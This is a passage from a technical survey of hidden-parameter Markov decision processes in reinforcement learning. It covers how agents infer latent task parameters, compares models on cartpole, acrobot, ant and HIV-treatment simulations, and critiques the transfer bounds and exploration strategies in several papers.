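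$$P \leftarrow P + F^\top \Sigma^{-1} F, \qquad h \leftarrow h + F^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

where $F$ holds the values of the functions at the current state, $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance and $\Delta$ is the observed change less the average dynamics. This is the calculation for the pushed cart with several parameters, and $F$ has taken the place of the strength of the push. In a state where $f_k$ is near zero the agent learns next to nothing about $w_k$, just as it learned nothing from a push of strength 0.

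The update treats the agent's best estimate of each function as exact, so the belief about the weights is too confident in states that the batch barely covered. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris could have accounted for the uncertainty in these estimates with more computation, but they found that the estimates alone gave large gains.

### Cartpole, acrobot and bicycle

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris checked the model's predictions on cartpole. The batch contained data that Sarsa, a standard model-free learning algorithm, collected on seven combinations of pole mass and length. They then tested 25 combinations. For each one, the agent used 50 transitions to estimate the weights, and they scored its predictions on 50 others. They compared the model with ordinary Gaussian processes that had no hidden parameter and learned from the pooled batch, the 50 transitions from the current combination, or both. They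 followed the same procedure on acrobot, with eight combinations of link masses in the batch and sixteen in the test.

The table gives the mean squared errors in the predicted change of each state variable.

| Predicted change in | Pooled batch and current points | Pooled batch only | Current points only | Hidden-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: cart position (×10⁻⁶) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 91 | 4.7 |
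| Cartpole: cart velocity (×10⁻⁸) | 11 | 11 | 76 | 3.3 |
| Cartpole: pole angle (×10⁻³) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 34 | 1.0 |
| Cartpole: pole angular velocity (×10⁻⁶) | 15 | 15 | 37 | 2.5 |
| Acrobot: first angle (×10⁻⁴) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 3.8 | 0.55 |
| Acrobot: second angle (×10⁻⁴) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Acrobot: first angular velocity (×10⁻⁴) | 7.0 | 7.2 | 16 | 3.6 |
| Acrobot: second angular velocity (×10⁻⁴) | 4.2 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
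| Acrobot: all four together (×10⁻⁴) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 2.0 |

In cartpole, the next position and angle depend only on the current position, angle and velocities, not on mass or length, and the hidden-parameter model predicts them no better than a pooled model does. Mass and length do affect the two velocities, and there the hidden-parameter model cuts the errors to about a third and a sixth of the pooled model's. Averaging the error over all four variables would hide this improvement (2.6 against 2.7, in units of 10⁻⁴), because the error in the angle is much larger than the others.

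The pooled Gaussian process improved very little with the 50 current points because it only adds them to a much larger dataset and cannot use them to learn about the current pole specifically.

The gains on acrobot are smaller, with the error on the angular velocities about halved, but they matter more for control. An agent that gets these velocities wrong will predict that it can swing up faster than is physically possible. The first section's comparison of 5 episodes against 15 comes from control trials in all sixteen settings, 30 in each. The agent with the hidden-parameter model planned with its current mean weights and came close to the performance of the true model by the second episode. Eight of the sixteen settings had also supplied batch data, so the test partly measures how well the agent recognises an acrobot already in its training data.

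In the bicycle task, the agent must keep a bicycle upright within a 60-metre square by turning the handlebars and shifting its weight, while random shifts disturb its balance. The batch had only two trials of ten episodes for each combination of height and mass, but the agent with the hidden-parameter model still led the agent with the pooled model by nearly 150 episodes.

The cartpole runs also show what the learner found. In all five runs it settled on four factors, although only two physical quantities varied:

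- The first factor is the average dynamics, and the predictions of position and angle used nothing else.
- The second affected both velocities and rose with the pole's mass and with its length. The product of mass and length appears many times in the equations for both velocities.
- The third affected only the cart's velocity and rose with mass alone.
- The fourth also affected only the cart's velocity and varied most between runs. It was generally higher at extreme lengths, and Doshi-Velez and Konidaris suspect that it corrects for more complex nonlinear effects.

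The model therefore uses three varying weights to represent two physical numbers, probably because it is a weighted sum. For example, if the change in the state is $\sin(\theta s)$, it is approximately $\theta s - \theta^3 s^3/6$ for small $\theta s$. The model then needs one function proportional to $s$ with weight $\theta$ and another proportional to $s^3$ with weight $\theta^3$. It cannot represent that both weights depend on $\theta$, so it estimates them separately.

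### Feeding the embedding into a neural network

Killian and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, revised the model in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017). They identify the weighted sum as the main flaw of the original version. The weights can scale functions of the state but cannot interact with the state nonlinearly, and the original model treats uncertainty about the weights and the state separately. As a result, they write, every instance had to visit the same combinations of states and actions during training.

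This requirement seems to come from the table of support points. If an instance never went near some support point, its Gaussian process predicts no change there, as at state 3 in the example above, and the Gibbs sampler treats that entry like any other. The table is therefore reliable only where every instance has data nearby. An engineer can meet this condition by driving a robot through the same positions in every run, but a doctor cannot put every patient through the same states of health.

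Killian and colleagues replaced the sum by a single function that takes the embedding as an input:

$$s' = \hat{T}(s, a, w_b) + \varepsilon$$

The model $\hat{T}$ is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of single values. Its prediction is the average over several sampled sets of parameters, and the spread of those predictions measures the model's uncertainty. The network also predicts all state variables together, whereas the original model handled each one separately and so could not represent correlations between them.

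Both the network and the embedding are unknown, and Killian and colleagues train them in turns. They first fit the network to a batch with 500 episodes from each of several instances. For a new instance the procedure is:

1. Draw an embedding from the prior and collect one exploratory episode.
2. Hold the network fixed and adjust the embedding, to reduce the mismatch between the predicted and observed next states.
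3. Hold the embedding fixed and adjust the network on the same data.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, with small changes each time.

The agent then learns its policy from episodes it simulates with the fitted model. After finishing the instance, it updates the network and the embeddings on the data from all instances.

The updates to the network and the embedding had to be small. With too high a learning rate or too many passes through the data, training failed in one of two ways. If the network changed too fast, its predictions stopped depending on the embedding. This happens because all the new data come from one instance and share one value of $w_b$, so the network can fit them through its own parameters alone and become a model of that single instance. If the embedding changed too fast, the network's predictions stopped depending on the state, for reasons that are less obvious.

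Killian and colleagues compared the new model with four alternatives in three simulated domains: a "linear" model that kept the weighted sum but used a neural network for the functions being summed, a pooled model, a model trained from scratch on the new instance, and a model-free learner.

The first domain is a toy problem in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. In one kind of instance, the actions north, south, east and west work as their names suggest and a wind blows along the horizontal axis. In the other, all four directions are reversed and the wind blows along the vertical axis. The wind gets stronger with distance from the start, and a wall blocks the goal on a different side in each kind. The agent loses 0.1 per step and 5 for hitting the wall, and it gains 1,000 at the goal.

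Killian and colleagues trained the network on one instance of each kind. They then used the first kind's embedding to make predictions in an area that only the second kind had visited. The network's uncertainty was three times as large there as in an area the first kind had explored, so it did not simply transfer its confidence from one kind of instance to the other.

After one exploratory episode, the agent with the new model outperformed all four alternatives. The linear model came next, with less accurate predictions and a less consistent policy. Killian and colleagues attributed these weaknesses to its inability to represent the nonlinear interaction, but that explanation is doubtful for this domain. With only two kinds of instance, a weighted sum can represent both exactly, because each function can be the dynamics of one kind and the weights can select the right one. The difference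 must lie in how well each model trains. Their explanation is stronger where $\theta$ is continuous and the agent meets values it has never seen.

In acrobot, the masses and lengths of both links now varied. The agent with the new model learned an optimal policy after one episode, and the other model-based agents needed two. This lead is small, and it cannot be compared with the earlier experiment's 5 episodes against 15, because that experiment used a different learning algorithm and varied only the masses.

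The last domain is a simulator of HIV treatment. The state consists of six blood-test markers: the viral load, the numbers of healthy and infected cells of two types, and the number of immune cells that target HIV. Every five days for 1,000 days, the agent chooses one of two classes of drug, both, or neither. The reward rises with the number of HIV-specific immune cells and falls with the viral load and with drug use. Killian and colleagues list 22 hidden parameters, such as rates of infection and cell death, though two are drug efficacies that depend on the chosen treatment. They created each new patient by adding random noise to the parameters, and discarded patients whose simulated physiology became unstable. The batch covered only five patients.

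The methods differed most here. The agent with the new model had the best policy after one episode, followed by the agents with the linear model and the pooled model. A single episode was not enough to train a model from scratch. All the methods learned good policies given enough episodes, so the hidden parameter sped up learning for each new patient but did not lead to a better final treatment. Faster learning would matter a great deal for real patients, but these patients were simulated and each curve averages only five runs.

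The network was also faster to train. In the toy domain, 300 episodes took a little more than 8 hours with the network and close to 70 with a Gaussian process. Killian and colleagues had modified this Gaussian process from the original model to take the embedding and the action as inputs, which raised the number of inputs from 2 to 11. Because training was so slow, they never ran a Gaussian process in the other two domains and used the linear model to represent the 2013 approach there.

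They had therefore changed both where the embedding enters and the type of model. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variable Gaussian Processes* (Sæmundsson, Hofmann and Deisenroth, 2018) changed only where the embedding enters. It kept the Gaussian process, added the embedding as an input alongside the state and action, and limited the computation by using a small set of representative points. In simulation, the agent trained on six cart-and-pole systems and was tested on four new ones, where it had to swing the pole up and balance it. It needed 8.1 seconds of experience on average, against 17.5 when it learned each system from scratch and 20.8 with a pooled model. On a double pendulum, the figures were 10.2, 25.9 and 13.7 seconds respectively. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from treating the embedding as an input, and a neural network is one convenient way to do this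 when there is a lot of data.

### What the learned numbers stand for

Killian and colleagues used five latent variables in every domain, although the toy problem has a single binary hidden parameter, acrobot has four and the HIV simulator has 22. More generally, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) state in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* that the learned variables are an embedding of the true parameters and usually differ from them in value and even in number.

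One reason is that the data cannot settle the units. In the bat example, $f_2$ could just as well be 19.2 degrees, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. More generally, suppose $g$ is any function that turns $\theta$ into a new number and can be undone. A model that uses $u = g(\theta)$ and the dynamics

$$\tilde{T}(s' \mid s, a, u) = T(s' \mid s, a, g^{-1}(u))$$

makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Mass, the logarithm of mass and 1 divided by mass are all equally good labels. A prior on the embedding narrows the choice but does not remove it. For example, the common standard normal prior looks the same after any rotation, so the axes of the embedding can point anywhere. *Learning What Matters* (2026), which deals with robot exploration, keeps to physical parameters such as friction in order to avoid the ambiguity of arbitrary units.

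Different physical causes can also have the same effect. On a level plane, the response of a uniform rod to a torque at its end depends only on its mass times the square of its length. A bat of 0.90 kilograms and 0.85 metres swings almost exactly like one of 1.02 kilograms and 0.80 metres, so an agent would struggle to tell which it is holding from swings alone. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, make the same point about robots, where a heavier payload and higher friction both show up as resistance to acceleration. They conclude that an agent should represent the effects on its motion rather than their physical causes.

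Learned embeddings can still vary in an orderly way with a system's physical parameters. Sæmundsson and colleagues inferred the embeddings of new cart-and-pole systems from only ten observations each. One direction in the learned space corresponded to the pole's length and another to its mass, with the lengths in the right order, although the agent never saw either quantity. Their kernel gives nearby embeddings similar dynamics, which probably helped.

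*Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a learner can recover the true hidden variables, except for their order, units and zero points. The main condition is that the training data cover enough different environments. The paper also reports how well several models recovered the parameters of a simulated pendulum from images, using a correlation score where 1 is a perfect match. When reconstructing a sequence they had seen in full, three models had similar errors (0.36, 0.38 and 0.40) but correlation scores of 0.98, 0.04 and 0.14. A model can therefore fit its data well even when its embedding is almost unrelated to the physical parameters.

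The mismatch began to matter when the models had to predict beyond what they had seen. The error of the model that scored 0.04 rose from 0.38 to 12.6, while the best model's error stayed at 0.36. These two models also differ in other ways, so a second comparison is more informative. In it, Ye and colleagues varied only which sequences their own model used to infer the hidden variables. The model scored 0.98 with an error of 0.35 when it used other sequences recorded in the same environment, and 0.91 with an error of 0.51 when it used the sequence it was predicting.

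For control, a good embedding may be all the agent needs, since its policy depends only on the predicted motion. The physical values become useful when someone wants to check the agent's estimates or give it outside information. If a simulator supplies the true values during training, the agent can learn to estimate them as well. The agent in *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) does this explicitly and feeds the estimates into its dynamics model and policy. Without such training, someone who weighs the new bat at 1.0 kilograms can't tell the agent directly, because nobody knows which embedding value corresponds to that mass.

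## Hidden parameters that set the reward or lie behind images

In the early papers' bat, pendulum and patient problems, the reward rule was fixed, so an agent could estimate $\theta$ from the dynamics. This does not work when only the goal differs between instances. A heavy payload slows a robot arm from the first step, but an unseen goal does not affect how the arm moves.

### When only the reward depends on θ

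If $T$ is the same for every $\theta$, it is a common factor in the belief update and cancels out:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{p(r \mid s, a, s', \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta} p(r \mid s, a, s', \tilde\theta)\, b(\tilde\theta)}$$

If the agent does not see its rewards either, the remaining factor drops out too, and $b' = b$ however long it explores.

In one example, an agent starts on square 0 in a row of five squares numbered −2 to 2, and can stay or move one square at a time. The goal is at square −2 or 2, with probability 0.5 each. At every step the reward is minus the agent's distance from the goal, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1.

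| Agent's step | Mean reward, goal on the right | Mean reward, goal on the left | Reward received | Belief in "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on 0 | −2 | −2 | −2.4 | 0.50 |
| Moves to 1 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.73 |
| Moves to 2 | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.999 |

The predicted reward on square 0 is the same for both goals, so the agent learns nothing there about which goal is correct. As it walks further from square 0, the two predictions differ more and each reward is stronger evidence.

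An agent that cannot see its rewards would keep assigning probability 0.5 to each goal. Its expected reward would then be −2 on every square, so no policy does better than standing still. If its prior for the right-hand goal were 0.7, it should walk right, and it would be wrong three times in ten.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study agents that see only some of their rewards, such as a plant-watering robot that gets feedback only when its owner is at home. They call a problem "hopeless" if any policy could be optimal, as happens when the agent never observes a reward. Their robot learns to predict the reward from the steps where it got feedback, and uses the predictions when the owner is away. This works because the reward rule does not change when the owner leaves. The method would not help a robot that moves to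 a new home where the owner likes the plants drier and never gives feedback.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes missing rewards from sparse ones. Suppose the reward is 1 on the goal square and 0 elsewhere in the row. The agent still observes its reward at every step, though it is usually 0. A zero on square 2 proves that the goal is on the left, while a zero on any of the middle squares is no evidence of where the goal is.

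The standard POMDP belief update uses observations but not rewards. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argued that rewards can help identify the agent's hidden state. If the tasks in a family differ only in their reward, the agent must use rewards to identify the task, unless it can observe something else that depends on the goal, such as the user's actions in a hidden-goal MDP.

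Learning from recorded data adds a further difficulty. Suppose an engineer trains one agent for each goal with the sparse reward and records what they do. The first agent always walks left and collects 1, and the second always walks right and collects 1. These records fit two tasks with one goal each, but they fit a single task with a goal at both ends equally well. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, call this MDP ambiguity. They prove that the data are unambiguous if every two tasks differ at some state and action that appears in the records of both. In this example, the data would be unambiguous if the left-walking agent had sometimes gone to the right end and received no reward.

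When only the reward differs and the engineer knows the training reward functions, the engineer can fix the problem without collecting new data, by relabelling a trajectory recorded in one task with the rewards it would have earned in another. Dorfman and colleagues tried this on a simulated point robot whose goal lay somewhere on a semicircle. Without relabelling, the trained agent came to believe the goal was at whichever point of the semicircle it reached first. With relabelling, its belief started spread over the semicircle and narrowed as it searched. Relabelling made little difference in tasks with dense rewards, where almost every step is informative. If the dynamics differ too, the engineer has to collect new data by running each agent's policy in the other tasks.

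### One latent variable or several

Perez and colleagues let hidden parameters affect both the dynamics and the reward, as when a robot arm has to deliver an unknown payload to an unknown place. They built two versions of the model. The joint version feeds a single latent embedding $w$ to both the dynamics model and the reward model. The structured version has a separate embedding for each thing that can vary: $w_d$ for the environment, $w_a$ for the agent's own body and $w_r$ for the goal. The dynamics model receives $w_d$ and $w_a$, and the reward model receives $w_r$.

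In the structured version the belief splits into independent parts. With only $w_d$ and $w_r$, and independent priors,

$$b(w_d, w_r) \propto \Big[p(w_d)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, w_d)\Big]\Big[p(w_r)\prod_t p(r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, w_r)\Big]$$

so transitions inform only the first factor and rewards only the second. Perez and colleagues checked this on a cart and pole with known equations but unknown motor strength, pole length and target position. Two hundred random steps were enough for accurate estimates of all three. When they moved the target in a later episode, only the estimate of the target changed.

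The structured version should also need less data. With three factors that take ten values each, a joint embedding would have to learn from a fair share of the 1,000 combinations, while separate embeddings only have to cover 30 values. However, somebody has to know during training which factors vary, though not their values, which is usually possible in a simulator.

The dynamics model is an ensemble of five neural networks, which Perez and colleagues chose because it represents uncertainty with less computation than a Bayesian neural network. Each network trains on its own shuffle of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the change in the state. The ensemble averages the five distributions, so its prediction is more spread out where the networks disagree. A second, smaller ensemble predicts the reward.

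In a new task the networks stay fixed and the agent infers only the embedding. It starts from the prior $p(w)$, a standard normal distribution, and looks for the normal distribution $q(w)$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, w) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, w)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part is large when $q$ puts more probability on embeddings that explain the data. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. The resulting $q$ approximates the Bayesian belief. The agent repeats the calculation every 10 steps, using 100 rounds of gradient updates each time.

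The agent has no trained policy and replans at each step. It draws 512 sequences of actions and simulates each with many particles. Every particle has its own embedding, sampled from $q$, so a sequence scores highly only if it does well on average under the agent's current beliefs about the embedding. The agent then draws new sequences near the best tenth, repeats the process a few times, and takes the first action of the resulting plan.

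### The ant experiments

The test robot was a simulated four-legged "ant". In one family of tasks, only the goal direction varied, and the reward was proportional to the ant's speed in that direction. This reward is dense, but the ant still has to explore to find the goal direction. If it walks north, a north-east goal and a north-west goal give the same reward, so it has to try another heading to distinguish them. In the harder family, one of the ant's legs also failed to respond.

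Perez and colleagues used eight compass directions and held one out for the final test. This left 7 × 4 = 28 combinations of direction and leg in the harder family. They trained on 12 of these and tested on 5 others, with five random seeds.

Removing the embedding from the ensemble isolates the effect of the hidden parameter. When trained on all the tasks together without the embedding, the ensemble did worse than separate models trained on one task each. Both versions with embeddings learned faster than the separate models, so they transferred experience between tasks.

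Perez and colleagues also compared their agents with PEARL, a model-free method that infers a latent context from recent experience. PEARL needed more than ten times as much training data. Some of that gap must come from planning with a model, because even the separate models needed unusually little data. On new combinations of leg and direction, the agents with embeddings did well from the first episode and beat a PEARL agent trained on up to 15 times as much data. PEARL is designed to perform well only after an episode or two, and Perez and colleagues did not tune it for the first one, so the early lead is less impressive than it looks.

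With two factors, the joint and structured versions did equally well on the new combinations, so this result does not support the argument about 30 values against 1,000 combinations. Perez and colleagues expect a difference to appear with more factors.

The structured version did outperform the others on the eighth direction, which no agent had trained on. Perez and colleagues count this as a test outside the training range, but it is a mild one. The directions are 45 degrees apart, so the eighth lies halfway between two that the agents had practised, and its reward equals the sum of the rewards for those two divided by √2. Every leg had also failed at some point in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would perform under dynamics more extreme than any it had seen.

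### When the state lies behind images

The ant reads its joint angles and speeds directly. A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixel values, most of them irrelevant to its task, and has to work out the state as well as $\theta$. A general POMDP covers this case but is usually intractable. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) starts from a narrower model, the block MDP, in which one state can produce many observations but each observation can come from only one state. For example, photographs of a room with different furniture can all show the robot in the same place. Each observation therefore contains enough information to identify the state, and the agent has to learn to extract it. If one image is not enough, for example because it does not show speed, the agent can use several in a row as a single observation.

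A hidden-parameter block MDP adds a $\theta$ that changes the transitions between these underlying states. The reward is again the same for all tasks, and the agent receives a label for the environment it is in, though not the value of $\theta$. There are three parts to learn:

- an encoder $\phi$ that turns an image into a short vector, the abstract state, and is shared by all tasks;
- an embedding $w_i$ for each environment label $i$;
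- one dynamics model that predicts the next abstract state from the current one, the action and the embedding.

The addition that matters most is a distance between environments,

$$d(\theta_i, \theta_j) = \max_{s,a} W\big(T_{\theta_i}(s,a),\, T_{\theta_j}(s,a)\big)$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the pushed cart, a push of strength $a$ moves two carts by $\theta_i a$ and $\theta_j a$ on average, with the same noise. If no push is stronger than 1, then $d$ is simply $|\theta_i - \theta_j|$.

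Zhang and colleagues train the embeddings so that the distance between $w_i$ and $w_j$ matches the distance between the model's predictions for the two environments. Taking the maximum over all states and actions would require too much computation, so they use an average over the states the agent visits. Matching the distances gives the embeddings a meaningful scale. Environments with similar dynamics end up close together, though the whole arrangement can still be rotated or shifted.

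### The transfer bound

Zhang and colleagues also ask how well what the agent learned in task $i$ carries over to task $j$. Let $Q^*_j(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ of task $j$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $\hat{Q}_i$ be the same quantity computed from the learned model of task $i$. Their theorem reads

$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*_j - \hat{Q}_i\big| \;\le\; \epsilon_R + \gamma\,\big(\epsilon_T + \epsilon_\theta + d(\theta_i, \theta_j)\big)\,\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

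Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in reward between two images that the encoder treats as the same state, and $\epsilon_T$ is the corresponding difference in what happens next. $\epsilon_\theta$ is the error in the estimate of $\theta_i$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Transfer is good if the encoder merges only images with similar rewards and similar outcomes, the estimate of $\theta$ is accurate, and the two tasks have similar dynamics.

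The inequality as printed is too strong. Suppose the encoder merges two states that each lead only back to themselves, one with reward 1 per step and the other with reward 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ their true values are 100 and 0, so any single value for both is off by at least 50 for one of them. But $\epsilon_R$ is 1 and the other terms are 0, so the printed bound is 1. The proof builds on *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015), whose lemmas give the right-hand side divided by $1-\gamma$, because a one-step error recurs at every later step. The corrected bound for this example is 100.

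The proof also has a gap in how it measures differences in dynamics. Jiang and colleagues add up the differences in probability over all next states. Zhang and colleagues replace that sum with $d$, which can be much smaller. If two noise-free carts move 1.00 and 1.01 from the same position, they are only 0.01 apart by $d$, but the summed difference is 2, the maximum, because they never land on the same spot. The replacement is safe only if nearby states have nearly equal values.

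Even with both corrections, the bound gives little numerical guidance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted return above 100, and the corrected bound exceeds 100 once $\epsilon_T + \epsilon_\theta + d$ is more than about 0.02. The bound does support the qualitative claim that transfer gets worse as tasks become more different.

For a finite amount of data, Zhang and colleagues add a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the least-visited pair of abstract state and action. Visits are counted across all training tasks, so every task helps improve the shared model. The proof assumes independent samples, but successive steps of one episode are not independent.

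### Results from pixels

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, changing one physical quantity in each family: the mass of a pole, the friction under a walker's feet, or the size of a cheetah's torso, a walker's foot or a finger. They ordered eight values from smallest to largest, trained on the second, third, sixth and seventh, and tested on the middle two and the two extremes. The extremes lie outside the training range, unlike the ant's eighth direction.

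Every method did worse on the new values than in training. Over ten seeds, the hidden-parameter agent did best in every family, and its lead was larger on the new values. A version with embeddings but no distance term did worse than the full agent, and embeddings alone did not reliably help on the cheetah.

These results are limited evidence that inferring $\theta$ helps. In the tests without adaptation, the agent used the average of the training embeddings instead of estimating one for the new environment. Its advantage in those tests must therefore come from the shared encoder and dynamics model, which the distance term helped to train. In three of the five families, the varying quantity is a size, which is probably visible in the image anyway.

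In a separate test that did involve inference, Zhang and colleagues froze the dynamics model, adjusted only the embedding to data from a new environment, and had the model predict 100 steps ahead. The error fell much faster with the distance term than without it. They also added the term to PEARL, with joint positions and speeds as input instead of images. The agent learned clearly faster in the cartpole task and one walker task, but they describe the gains in the other environments as "quite small".

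A shared encoder does not seem to emerge without such extra training. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) trained two model-based agents in one room of a four-room grid and tested their predictions in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. Prediction errors grew in the new rooms when the input was the agent's position in the whole grid, but stayed much more stable when it was the distances to nearby obstacles, which do not depend on where the room is. For the agent that learned its own internal representation, a simple readout fitted in the first room did not always work in the next.

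The hidden-parameter block MDP needs a label for each environment and a reward that never changes. A follow-up paper, *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (Sodhani, Meier and colleagues, 2021), removes both restrictions. Its distance between tasks adds the difference in reward to the difference in dynamics, and a neural network estimates the embedding from the last few transitions, including their rewards. The method assumes that some fixed number of steps, $k$, is enough to identify the task approximately. In the row of five squares with the sparse reward, this holds for an agent that walks to one end but fails for an agent that spends its $k$ steps in the middle.

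## Acting while the parameter is uncertain

An agent that estimates $\theta$ from its own experience partly chooses its own evidence, as in the row of five squares. Researchers have given agents four main ways to act before they know $\theta$:

- In belief planning, the agent plans with its whole belief and takes into account that the belief will change as it acts.
- In plug-in planning, it replaces the belief with a single estimate of $\theta$ and plans as if the estimate were true.
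- A latent-conditioned policy, which the agent learns in advance on many task instances, takes the estimate of $\theta$ or its embedding as an extra input.
- A belief-conditioned policy, also learned in advance, takes a summary of the whole belief as input.

### When a costly push pays for itself

Suppose the agent pushing the cart gains a point for every metre it moves the cart forward and loses one for every metre backward. It can push with any strength $a$ from 0 to 1 and loses $c$ points per unit of strength, so a push earns $(\theta - c)a$ points on average. If the agent knew $\theta$, it would push at full strength when $\theta > c$ and otherwise not push.

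Let $c = 1.3$. Under the prior $\theta \sim N(1, 0.25)$, 27 percent of carts are worth pushing, and a full push on a random cart loses 0.3 points on average. But a push also gives information about $\theta$. A full push adds 25 to the prior precision of 4, a push of strength 0.2 adds 1, and standing still adds nothing.

Consider an agent that makes one full push as a probe and then looks at its new mean estimate $m'$. If $m'$ is above $c$, it pushes at full strength on all remaining steps, and otherwise it stops. Before the probe it doesn't know $m'$, but it knows how $m'$ is distributed. The distribution is normal with mean 1, and its variance is the amount by which the probe reduces the agent's uncertainty, $0.25 - 1/29 \approx 0.216$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is therefore 0.464. The average gain on each later step is

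$$\mathbb{E}[\max(m' - c,\, 0)] = \sigma\,\varphi(z) - (c-1)\,\Phi(-z), \qquad z = \frac{c-1}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For $c = 1.3$ this comes to 0.073 points. The probe costs 0.3, so it pays for itself if at least five steps remain after it.

| Cost per unit of push, $c$ | Average loss on the probe | Average gain per later step | Later steps needed |
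|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.139 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.102 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.073 | 5 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 28 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.003 | about 390 |

At $c = 1.3$, an oracle that knows the parameter would gain 0.084 points per step on average, so a single push achieves 86 percent of the possible gain. A weaker push of strength 0.2 is less worthwhile here. It loses a fifth as many points but brings only about an eighth of the gain, and it takes seven later steps to recover the loss.

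These thresholds are slightly pessimistic, because an agent that may push again when the first result is close to $c$ can only do better. But a probe is never worthwhile on the last step.

### Plug-in planning

A plug-in planner starts with the estimate $\hat\theta = 1$. At $c = 1.3$ it calculates that every push loses 0.3 points, so it stands still. Standing still doesn't increase the precision, so the estimate stays at 1 and the planner never pushes. If the cart's true $\theta$ is 2, the planner misses out on 0.7 points at every step of the task.

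The reason is visible in the equation the planner solves:

$$V(s;\hat\theta) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, \hat\theta)\, V(s';\hat\theta) \Big)$$

The same $\hat\theta$ appears on both sides. In the equation for a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the value on the right depends on the updated belief $b'$, so an action can be good because of how it changes the belief. Here no action changes $\hat\theta$ within the plan, so information has no value.

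The agent may still learn without planning to. If $c = 0.9$, the same planner pushes because the expected gain is 0.1. If the cart is bad, the agent observes this and stops. A plug-in planner can therefore correct its optimistic mistakes, but some of its pessimistic mistakes are permanent.

In their 2016 paper, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris mention both a policy based on a point estimate and planning over beliefs, and their own agent used the estimate. It did well on the acrobot, probably because swinging up a pendulum requires torque, and applying torque reveals the masses. Killian and colleagues' agent follows a randomly initialised policy for its first episode in a new instance and occasionally takes random actions later. Random actions would free the agent from the trap with the cart, but it loses the same reward by taking them whether five hundred steps remain or none.

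### Planning over beliefs

A computer can calculate the optimal plan for the cart almost exactly, since the belief is just two numbers. Larger problems are much harder, and *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) lists three obstacles: the designer usually does not know how $\theta$ enters the dynamics and reward, the belief update is often intractable, and planning over beliefs is typically intractable even with the correct belief.

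Sampling can reduce the computation. The planner that Guez and colleagues proposed in 2012 simulates many possible futures, each with a single value of $\theta$ drawn from the current belief and held fixed. It never has to apply Bayes' rule inside a simulation. It averages the results over all simulated futures that share the same history, and each value of $\theta$ contributes only as often as it produces that history. The averages therefore reflect what the agent would know after observing the history.

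*VariBASed* (2026) combines planning of this kind with neural networks that learn the belief from data. Its planner uses sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates many possible futures, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. In early experiments on small problems, the agent performed better when it used less computation for training and more for planning while it acted. The paper leaves longer histories and more varied tasks for future work.

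### Policies that take the parameter as input

Planning at every step is slow, but an agent can avoid it by learning a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ in advance. In a new task instance, it only has to estimate $\theta$ and pass it to the policy.

Direct Policy Transfer (Yao and colleagues, 2018) first finds a good policy for each training instance, then trains a single policy to imitate them all, with the estimated embedding as an additional input. In *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2019) object that the imitating policy is trained only on states that good policies visit, so it may fail when the agent reaches other states or its estimate is inaccurate. They also consider it wasteful to train many policies and then discard them. Finally, they point out that in a new instance the agent must begin with a placeholder value for the embedding,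 and the actions it chooses using that value may never reveal the true one.

The last objection applies to any policy of this kind. If a policy always received the true $\theta$ in training, gathering information never improved its return, so training did not teach it to probe. On the cart with $c = 1.3$, the right action also depends on how uncertain the estimate is. An agent whose estimate is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 should push if enough steps remain, but with a standard deviation of 0.02 it should stand still. A policy that receives only the estimate has to do the same in both cases.

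Yang and colleagues split the episode in two. A probe policy acts for the first few steps, for example five, or about 5 percent of the episode. An encoder network turns the record of these steps into an estimated embedding, which a single control policy uses until the end. The agent needs no rewards at test time, which suits cases such as a patient whose outcome appears only much later. It earned significantly higher rewards than the 2017 method of Killian and colleagues, and its test-time computation was orders of magnitude faster.

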